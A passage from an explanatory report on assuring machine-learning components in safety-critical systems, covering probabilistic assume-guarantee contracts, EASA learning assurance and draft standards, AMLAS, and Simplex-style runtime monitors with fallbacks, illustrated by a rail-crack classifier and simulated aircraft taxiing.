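Smaller faults test whether the evaluator is sensitive enough. An engineer could take the classifier that missed 50 cracks and reverse its output on 20 of the cracks it found. The evaluator should then report exactly 70 misses. These tests can show that the evaluator counts correctly and penalises the faults the engineer thought of, but not that the labels are right or that no test images leaked into training.

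### Contracts between the parts

Each of these tests holds only under certain conditions, and a contract makes the conditions explicit. Formally, a contract is a pair C = (A, G). The assumption A is a set of inputs or operating conditions, and the guarantee G is a set of acceptable pairs of inputs and outputs. A part M satisfies the contract if

for every x in A, the pair (x, M(x)) is in G.

The contract does not cover inputs outside A. If one part passes its output to another, every output that the first part's guarantee allows must fall within the second part's assumption. An engineer can then reason from the first part's assumption to the second part's guarantee without analysing both parts together.

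Under the same definition, a new part can replace an old one if it works under at least the same conditions and its guarantee is at least as strict. Zheng and colleagues argue that an engineer who updates a learned component need not verify the whole system again if the new component meets the same contract and preserves the meaning of the data it exchanges. The component approach could save the most work here, since developers may retrain a model many times.

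A learned model will rarely satisfy an absolute guarantee such as "never misses a crack". A probabilistic contract instead requires

Pr(G | A) ≥ p,

which means that the guarantee holds with probability at least p when the assumption is met. To find how often it holds overall, the engineer also needs the probability of the assumption:

Pr(G) ≥ Pr(A) × p.

This lower bound counts every case outside the assumption as a failure, because the contract gives no reason to expect anything better.

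### What an unmet assumption costs

Suppose the rail classifier misses 5% of cracks when image quality is in range, and image quality is in range for 98% of the photographs of cracked rails. The classifier might miss every crack in the remaining 2%. The overall miss rate is therefore at most

0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.049 + 0.02 = 0.069, or 6.9%.

The unmet assumption contributes 2 of the 6.9 percentage points, nearly a third of the total, although it affects only one photograph in fifty. If the classifier found half the cracks in the poor images, the overall rate would be 5.9%. The railway could use that figure only if somebody had tested the model on poor images, and the contract would have to include the result.

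The following table shows how the bound changes with the two inputs.

| Case | Image quality in range | Cracks missed in range | Overall misses, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 98% | 5% | 6.9% |
| Model with half the miss rate | 98% | 2.5% | 4.45% |
| Perfect model | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| Better camera | 99.5% | 5% | 5.5% |
| Cracks often in poor light | 90% | 5% | 14.5% |

Even a perfect model leaves a bound of 2%, so beyond some point the railway has to improve the camera or extend the contract to poorer images. The last row shows an easy mistake, which is to use the figure for all photographs when the 98% has to describe photographs of cracked rails. A railway is more likely to know the figure for all photographs, but it will be too optimistic if cracks are more common in wet tunnels, where pictures are also worse.

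Each additional part adds a factor to the product. Suppose the outflow controller delivers 99% of the alerts that the classifier raises for cracks in good photographs. The probability that a crack appears in a good photograph, is classified correctly and is reported to the crew is then 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 92.2%, so at most 7.8% of cracks would go unreported. The calculation doesn't assume that the failures are independent, because each figure describes only the cases that passed the previous stage. A 99% delivery rate measured on alerts from open track would therefore be the wrong figure to use if the radio link often fails in tunnels.

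### A separate contract for each situation

Image quality is rarely just in or out of range. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, published in August 2026, propose a method that divides the operational domain into situations, such as rain at night, and gives a component a separate contract for each. The method records how often the component succeeds in a situation and how much evidence supports that figure. With r successes and s failures, the calculation is

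b = r / (r + s + 2),  u = 2 / (r + s + 2),  E = b + u/2,

where b is the belief that the component works, u is the remaining uncertainty and E is the expected success rate. With no data, u is 1 and E is 0.5. As observations accumulate, u shrinks and E approaches the observed rate. When nobody is sure which situation applied, the method divides the observation. If rain was 80% likely, a failure adds 0.8 to the failures for rain and 0.2 to those for dry weather.

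Herd and colleagues first tested the method in a simulation with eight situations, each with a failure rate they chose. Over 5,000 cycles, the estimates converged on the chosen rates, with wider uncertainty ranges for the rare situations. This test resembles the known-answer test for a parameter controller. The simulation gave each situation a fixed failure rate and always identified the situation correctly, so the test shows that the calculation works when its assumptions are true.

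The second experiment ran the YOLOv12 object detector on driving images from a public dataset and recorded whether the detector found each person.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Expected success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

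The overall success rate of 0.653 is close to the rate on clear days but far above the rate in fog at dawn or dusk. A contract that gave only the overall rate would hide both the poor performance in fog and the small sample of 22 people behind that result. When Herd and colleagues recombined the situations into one guarantee, the expected rate was still 0.653, but the uncertainty was about 21 times as high. The rate could hardly have changed, because they weighted the situations by their frequency in the same images. A railway could instead use the frequencies on its own routes. If a detector with these scores operated in clear daylight 90% of the time and in fog at dawn or dusk 10% of the time, its expected success rate would be 0.61.

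The method depends on putting each observation in the right situation. Herd and colleagues simulated errors by moving some clear-day evidence into other situations, and concluded that this mainly made the situations look alike and did not produce false confidence. Their conclusion seems too favourable for rare situations. One per cent of the clear-day evidence is about 42 observations, nearly twice the number of real observations for fog at dawn or dusk. By the formula above, moving them there by mistake would double the contract's expected success rate to about 0.51 and reduce its uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.030.

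The work has other limits, most of which Herd and colleagues acknowledge. The number of situations doubles with each yes-or-no condition, so ten conditions would create 1,024, many with almost no data. The method counts a missed person nearby the same as one far away, and it never discounts old evidence, even if performance has since drifted. The experiments cover only single components. A perception component's contract could in principle support a planning component's assumptions, but Herd and colleagues leave composed contracts to future work. *CUBICS* is therefore good evidence that situation-specific contracts reveal more than one average does, but it does not yet show that they can be combined into a safety argument.

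### Joining contracts at the interfaces

According to Zheng and colleagues, a learned component's contract should state its assumptions about conditions such as sensor quality, the environment and delays, and describe its expected outputs, including their uncertainty and response time. They call this a record of expectations, which becomes a guarantee only when evidence supports it.

The interface has to preserve the meaning of the data as well as its format. Suppose the rail system's classifier software reports a crack at position 12.4 in miles, but the crew's software reads the number as kilometres. The number passes any schema check, and the crew inspects the wrong stretch of track. Zheng and colleagues want interfaces to specify units, coordinate systems, how long a result is valid, where it came from, and how the component reports that it can't give an answer.

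They treat transformations between representations as something to verify separately. A step that converts a 55% chance of a crack into the word "sound" discards information that the next part might need. A later calculation could then be correct in every step and still give a wrong description of the rail. Their agenda includes no experiment that applies contracts throughout a complete system. They list composition as an open research problem and say that evidence about components does not by itself show that the whole system is safe.

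Research on a different kind of guarantee shows why combining the parts' guarantees arithmetically can fail. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveys algorithms that use predictions to improve their results while limiting the damage from bad predictions. Each algorithm's guarantee is relative to the best possible result on its own input. In a pipeline, one algorithm's output changes the next one's input, which changes the best possible result for that next algorithm. Zhao and colleagues conclude that engineers can't simply multiply the separate guarantees. They also need a limit on how much each stage can worsen the problem it passes on.

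They give a similar condition for errors. If the first part's output error is at most e, the connection magnifies differences by at most a factor of L, and the transfer adds an error of at most n, then the error in the next part's input is at most L × e + n. With e = 2, L = 3 and n = 1, the limit is 7. This could work for a stage that adjusts brightness or crops a photograph. It's much less useful after a classifier, where a tiny change in the image may switch the label from "cracked" to "sound", so no useful value of L exists.

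Zhao and colleagues also qualify the claim that models are easy to replace. A guarantee still holds after the model is replaced only if it holds whatever the model predicts, or if the new model satisfies every assumption behind the guarantee. Suppose a retrained rail classifier still misses 5% of cracks, but nearly all the missed cracks are now of one type that the railway's other inspections also tend to miss. The classifier still meets its original contract, but the railway is less safe. The contract should have limited the miss rate for each type of crack.

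### Three layers for language-model agents

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues make the most ambitious recent claim for contracts in their position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (May 2026). They argue that language-model agents, programs in which a language model makes plans and acts on them through software tools or machines, need three separately certified layers, with each layer's guarantee supplying the next layer's assumption. Their example is a care-home robot that visits residents and brings them water. The user layer checks the robot's plan against its instructions, policies and ethical rules. The operational layer checks whether the robot is certified for the current conditions. The functional layer controls its movements, for example by limiting the force of its arm.

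They give an example in which the layers have success probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. From these figures alone, an engineer can conclude that the probability of all three succeeding is at least 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77. Conditional probabilities give a better estimate, as in the rail example. If the operational layer succeeds in 94% of the cases that pass the user layer, and the functional layer succeeds in 96% of the cases that pass both, the probability that all three succeed is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or about 0.857.

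Some of the other arithmetic is wrong. Bensalem and colleagues present a second lower bound, which adds the probabilities that each pair of layers fails together. It omits a correction for cases in which all three fail, which makes it an upper bound. With their numbers, this supposed minimum is 0.830, higher than the exact value of 0.826 from the same inputs. Their other exact formula gives the 0.857 above for the same system. The two exact results differ because the inputs conflict. The conditional figure of 94% implies that the user and operational layers fail together in 4.3% of cases, whereas the other calculation uses 2%. These mistakes don't affect the simple bound of 0.77, but a safety case that used 0.830 as a minimum would overstate the evidence.

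They also say that strengthening one layer can't compensate for weakness in another. This is true in their example, where the operational layer becomes much worse, but not in general. If that layer's conditional success fell only from 94% to 92%, raising the user layer's from 95% to 99% would bring the total to 0.874, higher than before either change.

The argument that three layers are necessary rests on three premises about when information becomes available. One is that a system must approve a plan's purpose before it observes the world, because physical actions are often irreversible. Irreversibility is a good reason to check before acting, but the system could still observe first. The robot could read its sensors, then check both its permission and its surroundings in a single step before moving. Some permissions depend on what it observes, such as whether a resident is resting.

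Bensalem and colleagues anticipate a combined check of this kind and reply that it would contain the separate layers in a hidden form. This reply makes their conclusion nearly true by definition, because any design with fewer layers counts as either inadequate or a hidden three-layer design. Their better point is that visible boundaries let an assessor examine each check separately, which is a reason to prefer three layers but doesn't prove that they are required.

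Another premise is that nobody can certify that the surroundings are safe before observing them. This is largely right for a robot entering a busy corridor. Bensalem and colleagues reject planning for the worst case, arguing that it would block nearly all useful activity. How much it blocks depends on the machine, since a slow vehicle that can always stop within its sensor range may do useful work under a worst-case limit.

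Zheng and colleagues describe how researchers have used reachability analysis, which calculates all the states a system could enter, to verify learned controllers in advance, including one for emergency braking. This is a counterexample to the remaining premise, that certification in advance must rely on a simulation or an excessively cautious limit because safe movement depends on a path that doesn't exist until the machine moves. Such a proof covers more than a few simulated cases and need not be too cautious to use. It does depend on how accurately the vehicle is modelled, so checks during movement are still valuable.

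Certifying the layers separately also helps little unless they fail for different reasons. Bensalem and colleagues accept that several layers may rely on the same language model, so a single misleading input could defeat all of them. They suggest using different models, or basing the movement controls on a separate physical model, but note that language models trained on similar data may still share faults. They ran no experiments and chose their probabilities with reference to published results for other systems. They list estimating these probabilities for a real agent as an open problem, because standard statistical methods assume independent trials and each step an agent takes depends on the steps before it.

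## The view that the model should be frozen and its training assured

A test result describes one version of a model. If the rail classifier's parameters change a week after the developer measured its 5% miss rate, that rate belongs to a version the train no longer uses. For this reason, aviation regulators ask the developer to stop the learning and submit one fixed model for approval. They also accept that nobody can review a network's weights the way a reviewer reads code, so they ask the developer to control the data and the learning process that produce the weights.

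The case for this approach is that many errors in a learned model come from sources engineers can inspect. Instead of a coding mistake, the cause may be a batch of mislabelled photographs, a missing season of data or a badly chosen loss function. In 2021 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed shifting assurance to the data and to "the learning and its verification", as Aviation Today (2021) reported. In a paper presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still holds that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process".

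EASA calls the approach learning assurance. It covers the planned actions that show, with adequate confidence, that the developer has found and corrected errors in a data-driven learning process. The resulting system should meet its requirements, tolerate disturbances, and generalise, that is, perform well on inputs it did not learn from.

### From requirements to data

Engineers often draw the development of an aircraft system as a V. The left arm runs down from requirements for the whole aircraft to the detailed design, and the right arm runs up from tests of small parts to tests of the whole. In its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), EASA turns the V into a W. The first half goes down through data and training and back up to a verified model. The second half goes down through implementing that model in software and hardware and back up to tests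 of the complete system.

The developer first states what the learned part must do and in what conditions. EASA separates the operational domain of the whole system from a more detailed domain for the learned part. For the rail system, the whole system's domain might list tunnels, rain and train speed, while the learned part's domain adds the camera's contrast and vibration blur. The learned part's domain can also be narrower. If the railway runs in snow but the classifier's domain excludes snow, something else has to inspect snowy track.

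The developer then writes requirements for the data's origin, accuracy, labelling, protection from corruption and fitness for the intended use. Anyone should be able to trace an image back to its source and reproduce each operation performed on it.

To check completeness, engineers can count the examples for each combination of conditions. Suppose they distinguish four kinds of lighting, five of weather, three speeds and four types of track for the railway. That makes 240 combinations, so 1,000 images would average about four per combination, and many combinations would probably have none. EASA accepts that no single method establishes completeness and that most cases need extensive expert judgement.

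The data must also be representative, meaning that conditions appear in it as often as they do in service. This can conflict with completeness, because adding photographs of snow at night covers a missing condition but makes the data less like ordinary railway service. The developer can report results separately for each condition and then weight them by frequency, if the true frequencies are known. Statistical tests can compare simple properties such as brightness, but EASA warns that these tests may be too shallow for images, since nobody can list every possible background.

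### Training, and a test set that wears out

The developer divides the data into training, validation and test sets. For safety-related uses, EASA wants no data point in the test set to appear in the other two, though it might accept some overlap when the stakes are low. This condition is fairly weak. Two photographs of the same crack taken on successive days are different data points, but a classifier trained on one has an advantage when tested on the other.

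Before training, the developer records the type of model, the learning algorithm, the loss function and how it relates to the performance measures, how the starting weights are chosen, and the expected scores. The developer must also confirm that the system cannot learn in operation, because the 2024 guidance rules out systems that can. During training, the developer keeps the error curves and shows that the process is reproducible.

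Engineers then evaluate the trained model on the test set. They also check its response to sensor noise, bad weather, inputs from outside its domain and inputs designed to mislead it. Separately, they test the learning algorithm by altering the training data, for example by replacing some images or adding labelling errors, to see how much the resulting model changes.

If the test reveals a weakness, the developer may add data or change the settings. EASA warns that doing so may invalidate the test set, and the developer may need a new one. For the rail classifier, that could mean another 1,000 photographs of cracked rails, which are expensive because cracks are rare. The rule is right, but it gives developers a reason to accept a mediocre result.

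### A bound on performance in service

One of EASA's objectives asks for a mathematical limit on how much worse the model could perform in service than in development. The generalisation gap is

G = |E_out − E_in|,

where E_in is the error on the training data and E_out is the expected error in operation. The developer chooses a tolerance ε and a small probability δ, and tries to show that

Pr(G < ε) > 1 − δ.

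EASA gives a classic bound as an example:

G < √[ (d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n ].

Here n is the number of training examples, and d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a family of models is by the largest number of points the family can label in every possible way. For straight lines dividing points on a flat surface, d is 3. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is then about 0.054, so the error in service should be within 5.4 percentage points of the training error.

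The same formula does not give a useful bound for a large network. If d were one million, ten million labelled images would give a bound of about 55 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would require roughly 3.5 billion images. EASA acknowledges that bounds for large models are often too loose without an unreasonable amount of training data, but it hopes researchers will find tighter ones.

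In the meantime, it suggests bounds that depend on the test set and not on the model's complexity. A standard one is Hoeffding's inequality, by which the true miss rate exceeds the measured rate by at most √[ln(1/δ)/(2m)] with confidence 1 − δ, where m is the number of test images. With the 1,000 cracked rails and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.039, so the developer could say with 95% confidence that a classifier with a measured miss rate of 5% has a true rate below 8.9%.

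That figure is usable, but it comes entirely from testing the finished model, so at this point an approach meant to assure training depends on evidence about the product. Both bounds also assume that the images are drawn at random from the conditions in service, so neither covers a new camera.

### Freezing and conversion

Once the trained model passes its checks, the developer freezes it and converts it into the inference model, the version that runs in service. Conversion removes what only training needed, such as the gradients used to adjust the weights, and turns the weights into constants. The developer may also change the file format or the arithmetic to suit a smaller computer. EASA allows these changes only if the model's behaviour stays within stated tolerances. If the developer prunes the network in a way that could alter its behaviour, the pruned version has to go through the learning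 checks.

From this point, ordinary aviation software standards apply, but the hardware standards don't account for some features of the graphics processors that engineers often use to run neural networks.

The developer next runs the test set through the inference model and explains any difference in the score. For the rail classifier, the engineers should compare the verdicts image by image, because both versions could miss 50 cracks out of 1,000 without missing the same 50. They then test the model on the target computer, and again with the real sensors attached.

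The last step, "verification of verification", confirms that the earlier checks were complete. For this, EASA asks for an evaluation that covers all pairs of operating parameters. If engineers take this to mean every pair of values, the rail example has 95 pairs to cover instead of 240 combinations, and a few dozen well-chosen images could include every pair. Most combinations, such as rain at night over a junction at full speed, might still be untested. EASA also requires quality assurance of the whole process, with a degree of independence that suits the application.

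### How the objectives fall on the four parts

EASA labels its objectives by stage of work: DA for requirements and architecture, DM for data management, LM for learning and IMP for implementation. It doesn't use the four-part division, but most of its objectives fit one of the four parts better than the others.

| Part | What the developer has to show | Main objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A described architecture; stable and robust behaviour before and after conversion | LM-01, LM-12, LM-13, IMP-04, IMP-06, IMP-09, IMP-10 |
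| Parameter controller | Justified algorithm, loss function and settings; reproducible and stable training | LM-02, LM-03, LM-05, LM-07, LM-11 |
| Data channels | Traceable, correctly labelled and separated data; specified processing in service | DA-04, DA-05, DM-01 to DM-08 |
| Accuracy evaluator | Documented scores on the test set; checked bounds; correct verification procedures | LM-09, LM-14, LM-16, IMP-08 |

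The data channels receive the most attention, which fits the theory that errors start in the data. Under LM-16, the developer confirms that test procedures and results are correct, but none of these objectives specifically includes testing the evaluator by running its scoring software on models with known faults.

The parameter controller can also go without close scrutiny. LM-03 requires the developer to qualify the training environment only as far as the safety argument relies on it. Bezzecchi and colleagues say the preferred approach is to rely on that environment as little as possible and concentrate on the static inference model.

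### The ML constituent

EUROCAE and SAE International, two bodies that write aviation standards, have had a joint committee on AI since 2019. Its draft standard is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. According to SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), slides for a meeting with the US regulator, the draft treats an "ML constituent" as a single unit for assurance. The constituent consists of one or more models and the data processing they need to run. Existing standards continue to govern the aircraft systems above it and the software and hardware below it.

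This boundary splits the ML component of *AutonoML*. On the inspection train, the constituent would contain the classifier and the software that crops and brightens each photograph. The parameter controller and the accuracy evaluator would stay at the developer's office, and the assessor would see only their records. That makes sense if the model is frozen, but it would not work for a model that kept learning on the train.

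The first issue of the standard covers only supervised learning carried out before deployment. It also excludes the most critical software. Aviation assigns software a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The draft applies only if the hazard analysis puts the software at level C or lower in the aircraft, or at comparable levels in air traffic management. EASA has set the same limit for early applications. The runway system that Paul and colleagues studied was at level A, two levels above that limit.

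The committee also leaves security and human factors out of the first issue. In its slides, it equates safety in machine learning with performance at agreed thresholds. This is a large assumption, and the certifiers' case depends on it.

### Learned systems, learning systems and the Collins trial

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which is static after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt in operation. The FAA will likewise begin with learned systems in less critical roles.

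The FAA has preferred to start from actual products before writing general rules. One of these is a function from the equipment maker Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, using a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins and the FAA deliberately chose it as a low-risk trial. The function is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

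Collins submitted a white paper describing the network's design, purpose and operating conditions. The paper also explained how Collins had collected the data and trained the network, including the tools and settings, and gave test results on accuracy, reliability and compliance with the function's requirements. Collins and the FAA then agreed how this evidence could satisfy the existing regulations, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, the document it uses to settle novel certification questions. The network's assurance requirements were not relaxed, even though it was only a small part of a larger piece of software.

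Darren Cofer of Collins co-wrote this account, which presents the project as proof that existing processes can certify new kinds of algorithm. That seems fair for a function of this type. But the network stands in for an algorithm that engineers already had, so Collins could presumably calculate the right answer for as many test cases as it wanted. As a special allowance, EASA lets the test data for such surrogate models come entirely from a high-fidelity model. For the rail classifier, no existing algorithm can show where the cracks are, and there is no pilot to notice a crack it misses.

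### The rules in late 2026

Neither the joint standard nor the European rules are finished. The first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Companion reports on use cases and reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027.

In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, which set out general standards for systems that assist people or work with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March and that the agency had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular fields of aviation. It was planned for 2026, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*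 (2025), but had not appeared by the time of Ryan's report.

EASA is extending its guidance beyond the simplest case. The proposed third issue of its concept paper, released in June (EASA, 2026), adds reinforcement learning, systems based on explicit rules and logic, and operations in which the human user may be absent. The formal rules are still at an earlier stage, and EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the rulemaking, bases the work on the second issue.

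### An argument at every stage

A developer can meet a long list of objectives without explaining why meeting them makes the system safe. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, address this by asking for a written argument at each of six stages. For each stage they supply a reusable argument pattern that the developer fills in with evidence. Their method, from the University of York, also concentrates on supervised learning before deployment, but it isn't specific to aviation.

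| Stage | Main evidence | What the argument supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements given to the ML component, with descriptions of the system and its surroundings | The component's place in the wider safety case |
| 2. Safety requirements | Requirements for the model, and a check that they are the right ones | The step from system hazards to model performance |
| 3. Data management | Data requirements, data sets and validation results | The suitability of the data |
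| 4. Model learning | The model and the developers' own test results | The choices made in development |
| 5. Model verification | Results on separate verification data | The claim that the model meets its safety requirements |
| 6. Model deployment | Results of integration tests | The claim that the component works safely in the system |

The first two stages connect the model to a hazard, which a data checklist cannot do. Hawkins and colleagues start from a requirement that a car 50 metres from a crossing shall identify pedestrians in their correct position. They translate it into a requirement that every box the model draws around a pedestrian shall be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole person.

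The translation shows how easily meaning can be lost. A model that draws no boxes satisfies the second requirement, and so does one whose boxes cut off people's legs. The developer would need further requirements for missed pedestrians and undersized boxes, and the validation in Stage 2 should reveal that these are missing.

For the rail classifier, the system requirement might be to find any crack that could break the rail before the next inspection. Engineers who know how fast cracks grow would turn this into a minimum crack length and a maximum miss rate. If another inspection method covers the same track, Stage 1 allows them to relax these limits. The AMLAS argument includes an explicit assumption that the system requirement is correct, which has to be justified in the safety case for the whole railway.

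The method also separates internal testing from verification. Stage 3 produces data sets for development, internal testing and verification. The developers use the first two in Stage 4, and the verification set is held back until Stage 5. The separation works only if the developers can't see the verification images beforehand. Otherwise they may fix the model's behaviour on those images without improving it on others.

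AMLAS allows a return to earlier stages when verification fails, as EASA's process does. Its advantage is that an assessor can challenge a specific inference, such as the step from a 5% miss rate to a tolerable risk, as well as check that a document exists. It does not ensure that the inference is right, because a developer can fill in an argument pattern badly.

General international standards for AI provide methods more than a route to approval. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), technical specification 42119-2, adapts an existing series on software testing to AI systems. A companion ISO/IEC draft, 42119-3, covers formal proof, simulation and other analysis, from initial planning to monitoring in production. It presents these methods as additions to testing and also covers models that evolve after deployment. A railway could use test techniques from both documents, but it would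 still have to decide what miss rate is acceptable and whether to freeze the model.

### Sound process, unsound product

Even a careful process can produce a bad model. In the earlier example, five training runs differed only in their random seed, yet four of the resulting classifiers missed about 50 cracks in 1,000 and the fifth missed 90. The data, algorithm and paperwork would be equally good for all five, so only testing the finished models would show that the fifth is worse.

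Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has raised this concern about ED-324, objecting that the draft emphasises development processes over evaluation of the deployed model. The FAA wants evidence about the model itself, including its expected error, how much confidence its outputs warrant, how sensitive it is to small input changes, and how it behaves inside and outside its domain. But the FAA's list also includes a check that the data covers the full range of valid inputs.

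Certifiers can answer that learning assurance already contains such tests. EASA requires the developer to measure the inference model's performance, test it in adverse conditions and run it on the real hardware. This is true, but it makes the tests of the frozen model the decisive evidence and gives control of the training a supporting role. That control helps to show that the test data is sound, that the approved file is the one the developer tested, and that engineers can find the cause of a failure.

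They can also reply that testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates. To show with 95% confidence that a classifier misses fewer than one crack in 1,000, the developer would need to test it on about 3,000 independent images of cracked rails without a single miss. Much rarer failures would require an impossible number of images, and conventional software assurance has always relied on disciplined development to address what testing cannot. But a reviewer can trace a learned model's requirements only as far as the data, and EASA's objectives provide no way to convert good records into a lower estimated miss rate. EASA acknowledges this weakness, and responds sensibly to it, by setting the ceiling at level C.

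The approach is harder to apply when the developer did not train the model. Many projects start from a network that another company trained. For these, EASA lets the applicant rely on the supplier's documentation for several of the learning objectives, and applies the data-management objectives only to a new test set. If the documentation is inadequate, the applicant has to meet the learning objectives directly, which may be impossible without the original data. Process evidence is therefore likely to be scarcest for the large, general models that developers have the most reason to reuse.

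The UK's Military Aviation Authority (MAA, 2025) is more cautious. In a regulatory notice, it warns that the differences between AI and ordinary software, especially in low-level requirements and their verification, may create risks that are hard to quantify in a system's safety case. It says it cannot yet prescribe a solution "without architectural mitigation", that is, without designing the rest of the system to limit the harm when the model is wrong.

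## The view that the model should be monitored and overridden in operation

To limit the harm a model can do, engineers usually add a runtime monitor and a fallback to the system. The monitor checks the model's inputs, its outputs or the machine it controls, and the fallback takes over when the monitor raises an alarm. The model can then remain untrusted, but engineers have to show that the monitor detects problems in time and that the fallback is safe. Both can be conventional software that engineers trace and test under existing standards.

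Monitoring is attractive because the monitor needs a much shorter specification than the model. For example, a developer can specify that an aircraft must stay on the runway, even though nobody can write down how to steer it from a camera image. If the monitor checks only whether the aircraft stays on the runway, the developer can also retrain or replace the model without starting the safety argument again.

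### The Simplex architecture

Much of this work goes back to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 article. The architecture pairs two algorithms so that, as Crenshaw (2008) summarizes it, the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains the principle with the example of sorting a list. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't verify a faster one. They run the fast program first, inside a wrapper that lets it reorder the items but not add, delete or change any. The wrapper then checks that the list is in order, which takes a single pass. If the check fails, or the fast program exceeds its time limit, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is correct whatever the fast program does.

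A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is right. Sha's solution is to check the state the command would put the machine in. The switching logic accepts a command from a complex controller if a simple, verified controller could still recover from that state. Otherwise the simple controller takes over. Some poor commands will pass this check, but they will only reduce performance, without making the machine unsafe.

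Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller was new and complex, while its secondary controller used control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

Engineers still have to verify that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the switching software or the simple controller, and that the simple controller runs on time and works correctly despite the faults they have assumed. They do not have to verify that the complex controller is correct.

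### Switching in time

A safe controller is no use if it takes over too late. Let R be the set of states from which it can keep the machine safe. If the monitor checks every Δ seconds and a switch takes a further d seconds to have any effect, the monitor should accept a command u in state x only if

Reach(x, u, Δ + d) ⊆ R.

Reach is the set of all states the machine could enter in that time, allowing for measurement errors and disturbances such as wind. If the condition holds at one check, the safe controller can still recover the machine at the next.

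A vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If the monitor checks every half second and the brakes take another half second to respond, the vehicle can cover 10 metres before it starts to slow, so the monitor has to act while an obstacle is still 35 metres away. If it lets the vehicle continue when the obstacle is 30 metres away, the next check comes at 25 metres and braking begins at 20. The vehicle then hits the obstacle, even though the monitor and the brakes both worked as designed.

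The monitor needs the machine's state for this calculation. If a learned model supplies the position, the monitor depends on the component it is supposed to check.

### A taxiing aircraft in simulation

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, 2023) studied this problem using a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. They trained a neural network on 40,000 camera images, all from clear mornings, to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. In each of 20 runs without a monitor, rain began after 20 seconds, the estimates immediately deteriorated, and the aircraft left the runway.

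Sinha and colleagues' monitor uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image, then tries to reconstruct it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike those in the training data. The fallback brakes the aircraft to a stop and needs only its speed, which comes from internal sensors that the researchers assume are accurate.

An unfamiliar image is not always one that the model gets wrong, so they had to find a sensible threshold for the alarm. They ran 100 simulated trips in which the true position was known. For each trip with a fault, they recorded the reconstruction error at the moment when the position estimate first exceeded its tolerance of 1.3 metres or 7 degrees. They then set the alarm low enough to catch most of these moments. With 99 recorded faults and a target of missing no more than about 10%, the threshold would be roughly the tenth-lowest error. The resulting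 guarantee for a trip is

Pr(safe) ≥ 1 − δ − 1/(n + 1) − D,

where δ is the chosen risk, n is the number of recorded faults, and D measures, from 0 to 1, how much the circumstances of a first fault differ between these trips and later service.

In 900 further trips, the share of faults the monitor missed stayed within the predicted limit at every setting. False alarms were close to zero for total risk limits as low as 5%. With the limit at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway, and more than 80% of the trips the monitor cut short would otherwise have ended in failure. Calibration took 100 trips, far less data than Sinha and colleagues had needed to train the network.

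The guarantee has two weaknesses. First, the monitor needs representative data, just as the model does. The experiment was designed to make D zero, because the test trips had the same mix of weather as the calibration trips. If D were 0.2 in service, a guarantee of 90% would fall to 70%. Sinha and colleagues say that nobody can bound D tightly without further assumptions. Second, the method needs more than 1/δ − 1 recorded faults to be useful. Ten are enough for a risk of 10%, but a risk of one in a million would take about a million.

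Other teams have avoided a learned monitor. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a taxiing demonstration in which a Collins Aerospace system estimated the aircraft's position from GPS, conventional detection of the centre line, and inertial sensors. The system could order the aircraft to proceed normally, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the estimates time to improve. The engineers deliberately used a badly trained network, and the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe, but the slides give no failure rates. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a later demonstration in which software chose between routes from a neural collision-avoidance planner and routes from a backup planner.

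Monitoring also takes computing time. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), the taxiing controller ran 33 times a second on its own and 25 times a second with a failure detector and fallback.

### Scoring the model when labels arrive

The obvious thing to monitor in the rail classifier is its accuracy, because the classifier doesn't steer anything and so has no position to watch. The accuracy evaluator can keep scoring the model in service if it receives the right answers, perhaps weeks later from a slower ultrasonic inspection.

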